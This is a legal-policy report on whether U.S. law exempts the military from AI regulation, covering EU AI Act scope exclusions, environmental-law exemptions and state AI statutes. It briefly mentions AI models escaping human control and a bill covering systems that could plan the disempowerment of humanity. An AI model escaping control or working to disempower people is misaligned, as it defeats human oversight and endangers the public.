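# National-security exemptions from AI regulation and U.S. military policy on artificial general intelligence

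## What counts as an exemption, a doctrine and an AGI-class system

A national-security exemption is a written provision that releases a military or intelligence body from a rule that would otherwise bind it. American legislators have put such exemptions into laws on subjects including pollution and privacy. The armed forces now buy the same general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models that businesses and the public use, while Congress is still arguing over how to regulate the firms that build them. This raises the question of whether American law already contains a written exemption that frees the military from AI regulation. A related question is whether the U.S. military has a unified doctrine for AI systems that approach or exceed human ability across most tasks.

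In the armed forces, doctrine means officially published principles that guide how forces operate. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues joint doctrine, which applies across the services, and each service also writes its own. Policy is a decision by officials about what the Department of Defense will and will not do. Strategy sets aims and the means of reaching them, and law binds the Department from outside. A Pentagon strategy paper on AI is therefore not doctrine, and neither is a directive that requires a senior official to approve a weapon before anyone builds it. A unified doctrine for very capable AI would have to be a joint publication, or at least a text that every service had adopted.

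In 2025 Congress ordered the Department to plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) but did not define the term. In this report, an AGI-class system is an AI system that can do most human cognitive work at least as well as humans. This is a working definition with no legal standing.

### The ranks of instrument

Officials write rules about AI into documents that differ greatly in force. The table lists these documents roughly from strongest to weakest, based on how hard each is to undo and how many people it binds.

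| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can withdraw it | Will a court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codified statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Anyone the text covers, including the president | Congress | Yes, if the plaintiff has standing and a right to sue |
| Uncodified public law | Congress, in the same way | Anyone the text covers, often a single department | Congress; many provisions also expire | Yes in principle, but seldom where the duty is only to report or plan |
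| Executive order | The president | Executive-branch officials; outsiders only where a statute gives the president that power | Any sitting president | A court can strike down an unlawful order; outsiders can rarely sue to have one carried out |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | As for an executive order | Any sitting president | As for an executive order, with secrecy as a further obstacle |
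| Pentagon directive | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense | The Department's civilian and military staff | The secretary or deputy secretary | Rarely |
| Secretary's memo | The secretary or deputy secretary | The offices it names | The secretary or deputy secretary | Rarely |
| Doctrine publication | The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, or a service | Commanders, who may depart from it for good reason | The chairman or service that issued it | No |
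| Contract term | A contracting officer and a company | Those two parties | The parties together; the government can also end the contract | Yes, usually for money |

After Congress passes an act, an office of the House of Representatives codifies the general and permanent provisions by sorting them by subject into the United States Code. The editors print some of the other provisions as notes under a related section and leave out the rest. An uncodified provision binds the Department just as much as a codified one while it is in effect. But Congress often writes uncodified provisions for only one year or one task, and they are much harder to find.

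The federal definition of AI went through this process. It began as section 5002 of Public Law 116-283, a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA, the annual defence policy statute), and is now section 9401 of title 15, as the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* shows. The same page lists Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on safe AI, under "Executive Documents". Appearing in the Code's notes did not protect that order, and a later one rescinded it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out. Anyone who finds an AI policy on a page of the Code therefore has to check which heading it is under.

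Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* describes executive orders as directives from the president to officials within the executive branch. They are numbered and published in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and they cite the authority on which the president relies. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, on advanced AI, is a typical example, in which the president gave federal bodies tasks and deadlines, some as short as 30 days. An order cannot repeal a state or federal statute, so when President Trump wanted to remove certain state AI laws in December 2025, he directed government lawyers to challenge them in court through Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, 2025). Presidents also end most orders with a standard clause stating that the order creates no right a person could enforce against the government.

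A presidential memorandum can have much the same effect as an executive order, with less publicity. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2000 that the label on a presidential directive makes no difference to its legal force. But a memorandum needs no number, and the president often need not publish it and can classify all or part of it. This matters quite a lot for national-security AI, because people outside government cannot debate a text they have not seen.

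The Department itself does most of the enforcement for entries lower in the table. A soldier who disobeys a directive may face discipline, but an outsider can't necessarily sue over the breach. The Supreme Court held in *Accardi v. Shaughnessy*, a 1954 immigration case, that an agency must follow its own regulations, but courts have been slow to apply that principle to internal guidance that confers no individual rights.

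The contract term ranks lowest because it binds only two parties and lasts only as long as the deal. But a company can sue the government for breach of contract, which nobody can do over a breach of doctrine. For an AI developer with views on how the military should use its model, a contract clause may therefore be easier to enforce than the Pentagon's own policies, although the usual remedy is damages rather than an order to stop.

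### Exemption, scope exclusion, waiver and override

Suppose Congress passed an act whose only provision required every federal agency to have an independent laboratory test an AI system before using it. The Army wants to plan supply convoys with a system that no laboratory has tested.

If a later section of the act freed the Department of Defense from testing the systems it uses in military operations, that would be an exemption. The department would still be subject to the act, and if it moved one of those systems to payroll, it would have to test the system.

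Alternatively, Congress might have defined "agency" in the act to mean a civilian agency. This is a scope exclusion. The act would never have applied to the Army, so the Army would have no conditions to meet or records to keep.

A waiver applies to one case at a time. For example, the act might let a named official, such as the Department's chief information officer, excuse this convoy system for ninety days, with reasons given in writing.

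An override comes from outside the testing act. The president might invoke an emergency statute and order the manufacturer to deliver the system untested, even though the act requires testing. The order's legality would depend on how a court read the two statutes together, and quite possibly no court would ever have ruled on it.

In every version of the example, the Army is running an untested system on the day the convoy leaves. The differences appear when something goes wrong. Under the exemption, investigators can ask whether convoy planning was really a military operation. Under the waiver, they can see who signed it and when. Under the scope exclusion, they have nothing to investigate under the act. The override leads to a lawsuit about presidential power.

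Without the testing act, the Army could still use its untested system, but it would not have an exemption, because there would be no rule to be exempt from. Every other agency would be equally free to use untested systems. Critics who mistake an absence of regulation for an exemption will look for a clause to repeal when they would need a new statute. Someone who finds no exemption may also conclude that the military must be under the rule, without checking that there is one.

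### Whether Congress has made a general rule

As of early December 2026, no general federal statute regulates the developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Repeated attempts at comprehensive legislation had failed by June, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026), which described a draft aimed mainly at frontier developers. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a framework that would suspend state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the framework did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

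By September, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Members of both chambers had by then introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Congress has not passed a general AI statute, and the White House has shown little interest in one. Vice President JD Vance said on 29 September that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Oversight under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it involves no licensing or advance clearance of models.

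In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the most drastic bill, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligent AI. They list no exception for the military. The ban might still not bind the Pentagon, because courts presume that the word "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government. The Supreme Court applied that presumption against the Postal Service in *Return Mail* in 2019. The word "entity" might or might not rebut it. If the enacted text doesn't settle this, the military could end up outside the ban through an unwritten scope exclusion.

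The Pentagon cannot be exempt from federal regulation of AI developers, because no such regulation exists. Any exemption would have to be from one of the narrower rules that do exist. Some states have AI statutes, the White House sets policy on how federal agencies use AI, and older laws such as export controls apply to AI companies as they do to other firms.

### "Super Intelligence" in official documents

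President Trump complicated the vocabulary on 29 September 2026 by signing Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The order requires every executive department and agency, to the extent the law permits, to replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

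The order defines Super Intelligence by using the definition of AI that Congress wrote in title 15. It covers any machine-based system that can pursue goals set by people and produce predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment. A spam filter probably meets this definition, as does the most capable model in existence. Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* that the change is linguistic and leaves the law of AI as it was. The phrase "Super Intelligence" in a Pentagon document written after September 2026 therefore does not mean that the document concerns an AGI-class system.

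The order appears to change only a label. Its preamble describes present frontier systems as far beyond what anyone envisioned when the older term came into use, which a reader could take for an official finding that superintelligence has arrived, but the borrowed definition and the way the name was chosen are evidence against that reading. Trump polled his followers on social media, with "superior intelligence" as the only alternative, and the winning name took 65% of just over 50,000 responses. Stanciuc (2026) observed in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order cites no other consultation.

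The phrase was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*. Technologists generally use it to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond that of the best human minds. Sanders and Casar set a lower bar for "artificial superintelligence". Their definition starts with systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the AGI-class system defined above. It also includes any system that could easily be modified to reach that level, and any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Depending on the writer, the term can mean ordinary software, a human-level system or something well beyond one.

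Usage within government is uneven as well. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that a Department of Energy announcement of "Super Intelligence" awards still used "AI" to describe half of the twelve listed projects. A federal Super Intelligence Task Force has issued guidance on corporate compliance, which has no particular link to superhuman machines. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for frontier models at or near the level the phrase implies. If he is right, "SI" will mean one thing in statutes and another in agency documents.

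A statutory definition might settle the matter, but Congress would have to enact it. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, until 28 November 2026 to submit draft legislative language, including possible changes to the definition of AI. As of early December, no text of a proposal is publicly available, though Kratsios may have submitted one. Giella, writing on 6 December, still gave the borrowed definition as the operative one.

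### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to each statute, memorandum, directive and dispute discussed below.

1. What does it cover? The answer depends on the definitions in the text, and a title or press release can mislead.
2. Is it codified? If not, an official may be able to withdraw it without asking Congress.
3. Does it release anyone from a rule? This means naming the rule, and checking that the body in question was under it to begin with.
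4. Who can invoke or waive it? A power that only the president holds differs in practice from one that a program office can use on a Tuesday afternoon.
5. Who reviews that? The reviewer might be a court, a congressional committee, an inspector general or a more senior official in the same building. Sometimes there is none.

Executive Order 14434 is an easy first case. It covers the words that executive agencies use in non-statutory documents. It is not codified, and this president or the next could revoke it. It leaves existing legal duties in place, so it exempts nobody from any rule about AI. The president can make exceptions to the order as freely as he issued it. The president's own staff would do most of the review, though a court could intervene if an agency used the new term in a way that a statute forbids.

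## What a written exemption looks like: the EU AI Act and U.S. environmental law

The European Union's general law on AI expressly excludes the military. The United States has no general AI law, but Congress has been writing defence exemptions into environmental statutes since the 1970s, and presidents still use them. These laws show how legislators word a military exemption when they intend one, which makes them a fair standard for judging the American AI documents.

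### Article 2 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for high-risk systems and puts separate duties on companies that market general-purpose models. Most duties fall on providers, who develop a system and market it or put it into use under their own name, and on deployers, who use one in their work. A public authority can be either, so without an exemption the Act could cover a defence ministry.

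In the text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 2(3) first protects member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body a state entrusts with the work. It then excludes AI systems that are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as well as systems not marketed in the Union whose output is used there only for those purposes. The second exclusion matters to the United States because the Act otherwise applies to foreign companies and agencies whose systems produce output for use in the Union. For example, the Act does not apply if the U.S. Air Force uses an AI system in Nebraska to analyse satellite images and the Polish army uses the results only for military purposes.

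The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on what kind of organisation uses it. The Act does not cover a private contractor running a targeting system for an army, but it would cover a city police force that borrowed the system from the army.

Because of the word "exclusively", a vendor can't escape the Act by finding one military customer. The details are in Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, which guide courts but create no duties by themselves. A military system comes within the Act if anyone uses it for civilian, humanitarian, policing or public-security purposes, even temporarily, and whoever uses it that way must make it comply. A company that markets a system for both military and civilian purposes must comply from the start. An army's own use of a civilian product, modified or not, still falls outside the Act.

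Suppose a company offers one general-purpose model across Europe, and a hospital in Lyon and the French army both buy it. The hospital builds a tool on it to rank emergency patients by urgency, and the army builds one to plan supply convoys.

The company has put its model on the market, so it has the duties of a general-purpose model provider, such as keeping technical documentation. The sale to the army doesn't reduce those duties. The hospital's tool is high-risk because the Act lists emergency triage among its high-risk uses. The hospital built the tool for itself, so it is both provider and deployer. The army's convoy planner is outside the Act, and the army needs no permission to use it. When the Rhône floods, the army lends the planner to the civil authorities to dispatch ambulances. While they use it, the planner is within the Act, quite possibly as a high-risk system, and the authorities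 have to make sure that it complies. Once the army goes back to using it for convoys, that use is outside the Act.

The example would be harder to resolve if the company had built its model only for armies. The main exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not AI models, while the exclusion for scientific research in Article 2(6) mentions both. A developer of a purely military model might therefore have to rely on the more general language about member states' powers.

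Article 2(4) exempts the public authorities of non-EU countries, and international organisations, when they use AI under agreements on law enforcement and judicial cooperation with the Union or a member state. The FBI could perhaps rely on it in a joint investigation with Europol, the EU's police agency, but the Pentagon would have to look to Article 2(3) for a military operation. The foreign body must also provide adequate safeguards for people's rights, a condition with no counterpart in Article 2(3). According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, the authorities that supervise police and judicial AI have to assess those safeguards.

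The European Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They rewrote the paragraphs of Article 2 on product-safety law and data protection, and added one that allows the Commission to remove duplicate requirements for some high-risk products. They did not change Articles 2(3) or 2(4). In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, both have the same wording as in the 2024 original.

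Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act is codified, in the sense that only the EU's legislature can remove it. But it is a scope exclusion, not an exemption.

### Whether states can relabel policing as national security

Human rights groups feared that police forces would use the exclusion to avoid the Act's bans, as Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* noted. Among other practices, the Act bans predicting crime from a person's profile alone and, with exceptions, real-time facial recognition in public. A government that wanted such a system for ordinary policing could claim it was for national security. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), described a similar fear about border management and pointed out that the member states have no common definition of national security.

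Defenders of the exclusion can reply that the EU had no choice because its powers don't extend to national security. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and Recital 24 of the AI Act cites that article as a reason for the exclusion.

The reply is sound, but it does not mean that a state may decide for itself what counts as national security. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Privacy International* (2020) that a state cannot avoid EU law just by adopting a measure to protect national security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, decided the same day, the Court tied the term to the essential functions of the state and to activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country. It has since held that the term does not cover road safety or the administration of justice. The European Commission's guidelines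 follow the same approach, and under them the Act applies to police who use AI to prevent or prosecute crime, to Europol and to the EU's border agency, Frontex. The guidelines are not binding, but a state that relabelled a system for predicting burglaries as national security would probably lose in court.

Counter-terrorism is harder to classify, because it can be a matter of national security or of public security, which the Act covers. The Court distinguishes the two by how serious and specific the threat is, which a developer can hardly know when it puts a system on the market. The Court has also confined the national-security exclusion in earlier EU law to purely governmental activity, but Article 2(3) extends to contractors. Vogiatzoglou's Verfassungsblog article argues that this may contradict the case law. The article also gives some reasons not to be alarmed. Data-protection law still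 applies to many of these systems, and a vendor that wants to avoid the Act has to build a separate product for security agencies, which may not be profitable.

What the objection gets right, I think, is mostly a matter of procedure.

The Court can correct a false label only if someone brings a case. Article 2(3) does not require an official to declare that a system serves national security, or to tell anyone about it, so a person the police wrongly put under such a system may never find out.

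### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature on 5 September 2024. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence from the convention without conditions. Its national security provision is closer to a conditional exemption. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions.

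The United States was among the first to sign the convention (Eunews, 2024), but it does not appear to have ratified it, and a signature alone does not bind it to the terms. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). American ratification would change little for the Pentagon, because the treaty would still not cover its defence work.

### Exemptions in U.S. environmental law

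American environmental statutes start from the opposite position. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on waste, requires federal facilities to obey federal, state and local waste rules "in the same manner, and to the same extent, as any person". Congress had to say so explicitly because states cannot normally regulate the federal government without its consent. The requirement covers military bases, but *42 USC 6961* allows the president to exempt them.

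The Clean Air Act has a similar provision, and the Endangered Species Act has a rather different one.

| | Waste law (42 U.S.C. 6961) | Clean Air Act (42 U.S.C. 7418) | Endangered Species Act (16 U.S.C. 1536(j)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can exempt | A waste facility of an executive agency | A source of emissions belonging to an executive agency | Any action by a federal agency |
| Who makes the finding | The president | The president | The secretary of defense; a committee must then grant the exemption |
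| Finding required | "Paramount interest of the United States" | The same; for hazardous pollutants, that control technology is unavailable and national security requires the exemption | That the exemption is necessary for reasons of national security |
| How long it lasts | Up to one year, renewable | Up to one year, or two for hazardous pollutants, renewable | No limit stated |
| What Congress is told | A report each January, with reasons | A report each January, with reasons | No report required by this provision |

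"Paramount interest" is a broad test. Neither statute defines it, and it does not mention national security, so a president could in principle use it to exempt a civilian agency. But a president cannot exempt a waste facility because the agency lacks funds to comply, unless he specifically asked Congress for the money and Congress refused.

The Clean Air Act also bars the president from exempting a facility from the standards for new stationary sources, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions for Military Activities in Federal Environmental Laws*. But it lets him issue regulations that exempt whole classes of uniquely military equipment, such as combat aircraft, if he reconsiders the need for the regulations every three years. This kind of exemption comes closest to what a military user of AI might want, because it covers a type of equipment wherever the armed forces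 take it.

Under the Endangered Species Act, the Endangered Species Committee, a panel made up mainly of senior federal officials, "shall" grant the exemption once the secretary of defense makes the finding. Read literally, this gives the committee no discretion.

### Groom Lake

Two lawsuits over the Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, popularly known as Area 51, show how the waste-law exemption works. In 1994 former workers and workers' widows sued, alleging that the base had burned hazardous waste in open pits and made people ill. They sued defence officials over the burning in *Frost v. Perry*, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to inspect the base in *Doe v. Browner*.

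The EPA inspected the base between December 1994 and March 1995. The waste law requires the agency to make its inspection findings available to the public, but the government considered information about the base classified. The trial court found no exception for classified information in the statute. It ruled that the EPA had to comply unless the president granted an exemption, and gave the agency time to obtain one, according to the appeals ruling quoted in MuckRock's *1994-1997 EPA Reports on Area 51 / Groom Lake / Nellis*.

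President Clinton signed the one-year exemption in September 1995. It released the base from any federal, state or local waste provision that would require disclosing classified information to an unauthorised person (Federal Register, 1995). The exemption was narrow, since the base still had to handle its waste lawfully.

Later presidents had to renew the exemption to keep it in force. President George W. Bush renewed it on 13 September 2002, and the Federal Register (2002) published his determination that December. The following January, Bush notified Congress, as the statute requires, in *Message to the Congress on the United States Air Force Operating Location* (Bush, 2003). He renewed the exemption again in 2003. No renewal from 2025 or 2026 is publicly known, though one may exist.

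In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the workers' case against the defence officials. It relied on the state secrets privilege rather than the exemption. Judges created this privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. The court rejected the workers' argument that Congress had displaced the privilege when it wrote the waste-law exemption. A written exemption may therefore be only one of several protections the military has, and the others may have no time limit.

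### Uses in 2025 and 2026

President Trump has used several of these powers since returning to office. In April 2026 he exempted Air Force jet training in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada from much of the Clean Water Act, which has a "paramount interest" provision like the one in the waste law. The White House's *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations* (2026) limits the exemption to one year from 20 April and keeps two sets of pollution standards in force. Trump added that the exemption should not be read to imply that the Air Force would otherwise have needed permits.

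A separate section of the Clean Air Act lets the president make a national-security finding to exempt private companies, not just the armed forces, from limits on hazardous pollutants. In 2025 Trump used this power to exempt dozens of coal-fired power plants and then chemical manufacturers.

In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth found that national security required exempting oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico from the Endangered Species Act. He argued that lawsuits over endangered species threatened to halt production, which would disrupt military operations and benefit Iran and Russia. The Endangered Species Committee approved the exemption on 31 March. It was the committee's first exemption on national-security grounds and its third of any kind, after those in 1979 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption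 of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

The exemption covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029. Regulators assume that a lease may last 40 years, so the exemption could still apply in the 2060s. It frees federal agencies from the duty to ensure that the drilling they authorise does not jeopardise a listed species. One species at risk is the Rice's whale. Federal scientists estimated in 2022 that 51 remained.

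Environmental groups sued. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Amended Complaint* (2026) called the committee's vote a rubber stamp and argued that nobody had filed the application that the committee needs before it can meet. A judge had refused on 27 March to block the meeting. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *First Amended Complaint for Vacatur and Declaratory Relief* (2026) challenged Hegseth's finding itself. The U.S. government's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 9 June, argued that the trial court lacked jurisdiction, relying on a provision that sends challenges to the courts of appeals. The Congressional Research Service notes that the statute does not settle whether a national-security exemption has to go through the full application process, and suggests that Congress could define "national security" for this purpose.

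### The features of a full exemption

The waste-law exemption has five features that can be used to test the American AI documents. A provision that lacks some of them can still free the military from a rule, but outsiders will find it harder to check.

1. **A rule.** Section 6961 contains both the duty to obey waste rules and the exemption from it, so it is clear what the president is lifting.
2. **A named decision-maker.** The waste law names the president, and the Endangered Species Act names the secretary of defense. Under the EU's Article 2(3) nobody has to decide anything, and a defence ministry can treat its own systems as outside the Act.
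3. **A required finding.** Even a test as loose as "paramount interest" obliges an official to put a judgment on record. The litigants in the Gulf case have something to attack because Hegseth had to make a finding.
4. **A time limit.** The Groom Lake exemption would have lapsed after a year if the president had not signed a new one. The Gulf exemption needs no such renewal.
5. **A report.** Congress learns each January which waste facilities the president has exempted and why. It can then amend the statute if it dislikes the answer, even when the facility is as secret as Groom Lake.

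## State AI laws and federal defence contracts

Because Congress has not regulated frontier developers, the binding AI statutes that American companies face come from the states. The four discussed here were passed by California, New York, Colorado and Texas. They regulate companies, including some that sell to the Department of Defense, but not the department itself. The legislatures took different approaches to whether a company still owes its state duties when the customer is the Pentagon, and Texas did not address the question.

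### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is the first enforceable U.S. framework for the most advanced AI systems, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. It applies to any developer that uses more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and the heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, by helping to build a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime unsupervised or escaping control. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

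Under section 5(d) of the act, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a frontier developer need not follow the act where it "strictly conflicts" with what the developer has agreed in a federal contract. A company with a defence contract therefore still has to follow the act unless it can point to a contract term that it cannot obey while also obeying SB 53, and even then it is exempt only from the duty that conflicts with that term. The act does not define "strictly", but the word suggests that extra cost or inconvenience would not be enough.

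The clause gives contracts unusual power. Under the Constitution, federal statutes and regulations displace conflicting state law, but the argument that an ordinary contract's terms do so is much weaker. California has agreed in advance to give way to those terms. A contracting officer and an AI company could therefore release the company from a duty under state law by agreeing to a term that forbids compliance, and neither would have to tell the state. Of the five features of a full exemption, the clause has only the first, a rule from which to release someone. No official has to make a finding, and the release lasts as long as the contract term does. If the attorney general sued, the company would probably raise the clause as a defence, and a judge would decide whether the conflict was real.

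This clause, section 5 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is uncodified, so someone who looks up the law in California's codes could easily miss it. The bill's title lists additions to three codes and does not include section 5, which is just as binding as the codified sections.

SB 53's codified definition of catastrophic risk excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer need not plan for what the armed forces might lawfully do with its model. The definition still covers risks from unlawful federal activity, so a California judge could have to rule on whether a military operation was legal. It is unclear from the text whether a contractor's own work for the Pentagon counts as activity of the federal government.

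New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it close to California's law. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same exclusion for lawful federal activity but no clause on federal contracts. Its only listed exceptions are for universities doing academic research and for Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state. The act also defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, so it would not cover a model that the Pentagon trained itself, but this definition does not exempt private suppliers.

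### Colorado and Texas

Colorado's 2024 AI act is the only one of the four laws to name the Department of Defense. It addressed discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, rather than the dangers of frontier models. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) exempted any company "performing work under, or in connection with, a contract with" the Department of Defense, the Department of Commerce or NASA. Another clause exempted any AI system acquired by or for a federal agency. Neither exemption covered high-risk systems that played a substantial part in decisions about employment or housing.

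The contract clause was a true exemption, since it released a company from the act only for its defence work. The clause on acquired systems reads more like a scope exclusion, because it put the system itself outside the act regardless of who built or ran it. A company relying on either clause had to prove that it qualified, a safeguard that California's SB 53 lacks.

Colorado's exemption for defence contractors has had almost no practical effect because nobody is enforcing the 2024 act that contains it. The act was due to start on 30 June 2026, but xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, challenged it in court, and a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace (2026), *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state's attorney general also said that he would not enforce it that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis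 signed a narrower replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*). As written, the new act leaves the old text, including the exemption, in place until the end of December.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no defence clause. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about individuals in seven areas, including employment, lending, health care and public benefits. A missile-warning system makes no such decisions, so it needs no exemption. A missile manufacturer in Colorado Springs that uses AI to rank job applicants is covered, as it would have been under the 2024 act. The loss of the exemption probably matters only for a few activities, such as using AI to score applicants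 for a Pentagon-funded scholarship. A contractor doing this would have been exempt under the 2024 act, but under the new one it may owe rejected applicants an explanation and, where commercially reasonable, a human review.

Texas's AI law, *H.B. No. 149*, took effect on 1 January 2026 and contains no exception for federal or defence work. Its bans on social scoring and on some uses of biometric data apply to a "governmental entity", which the act defines as a body of the state or its subdivisions. Under that definition, the bans do not cover the Army.

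Other bans in the Texas law apply to any "person", including a defence contractor. One forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage someone to "harm another person". Read literally, this could cover software that recommends targets to an artillery crew at a Texas base. The legislators were presumably thinking of chatbots, since the same list starts with self-harm and suicide. The Texas attorney general, who alone can sue under the act, is unlikely to sue on that reading. But if that happened, the supplier would have no written exception to rely on and would have to base its defence on the federal Constitution.

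### Why states cannot regulate the Pentagon directly

Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court relied on the clause to strike down a Maryland tax on the Bank of the United States, reasoning that a state with the power to tax a federal institution could destroy it. Later courts developed this into the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, which bars states from regulating the federal government directly without the consent of Congress, and from discriminating against the federal government or its contractors.

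In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court applied the ban on direct regulation to the military. Kentucky wanted federal facilities, including the Army's Fort Knox, to obtain state air-pollution permits. The Court held that they did not have to, because Congress had not clearly consented. Congress amended the Clean Air Act the following year to give clearer consent. It has given no such consent for state AI laws, so California could not make the Army publish a safety framework even if it deleted every reference to the federal government from SB 53.

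The leading modern case on discrimination is *United States v. Washington* (2022). Washington State had made it easier for federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation for illness. The Court unanimously struck the law down because it singled out the federal government for higher costs. A state that wrote special AI rules for Pentagon suppliers would face the same problem.

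However, a company that sells to the government does not gain the government's full immunity. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Court upheld state rules that required suppliers to label liquor bound for military bases and report their shipments, even though the rules could raise the price the military paid. The reporting duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are fairly similar to those rules, which suggests that a Pentagon contractor must normally comply with them.

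New York's law may be more vulnerable where it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that Arkansas could not require a licence from a contractor building on an Air Force base, because federal officials had already judged the contractor fit for the job. New York could answer that it asks for ownership details, contacts and a share of the regulator's costs, and does not assess developers' competence. New York's argument seems stronger, but no court has ruled on it.

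The government-contractor defence protects companies when someone sues them over an injury. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash because, his father alleged, the escape hatch opened outwards and the water pressure held it shut. The Court held that state law cannot make a military supplier liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

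- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The defence is hard to apply to AI. The Court observed in *Boyle* that if the government orders a stock helicopter by model number, it has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens. That reasoning would weaken the defence for a company that sold the Pentagon its ordinary commercial AI model. A company that built a model to order for the military would have a better chance, though it is hard to write reasonably precise specifications for how a large model will behave. *Boyle* was also a suit for damages, and it is an open question whether the defence could block a civil penalty under a statute like SB 53.

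### One model, two customers

Suppose a San Francisco company with revenue of $2 billion trains a frontier model and sells it to the public. It also supplies the Pentagon with a version that it fine-tuned on military documents and that refuses fewer requests. The Pentagon runs this version on a classified network, and the contract forbids the company to disclose how the version performs. The table lists the company's main duties under SB 53.

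| Duty | Public version | Pentagon version |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Applies | Applies, but the company can leave out risks from lawful federal activity |
| Publish a transparency report before release | Applies | Applies if the version is "substantially modified"; the company may redact it for national security |
| Report serious incidents to the state within 15 days | Applies | Applies unless a contract term forbids the report |
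| Send the state regular summaries of risk from the company's internal use | Applies | Applies to the company's own use of the version, not to the Pentagon's |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Applies | Applies unless a contract term forbids the disclosure |

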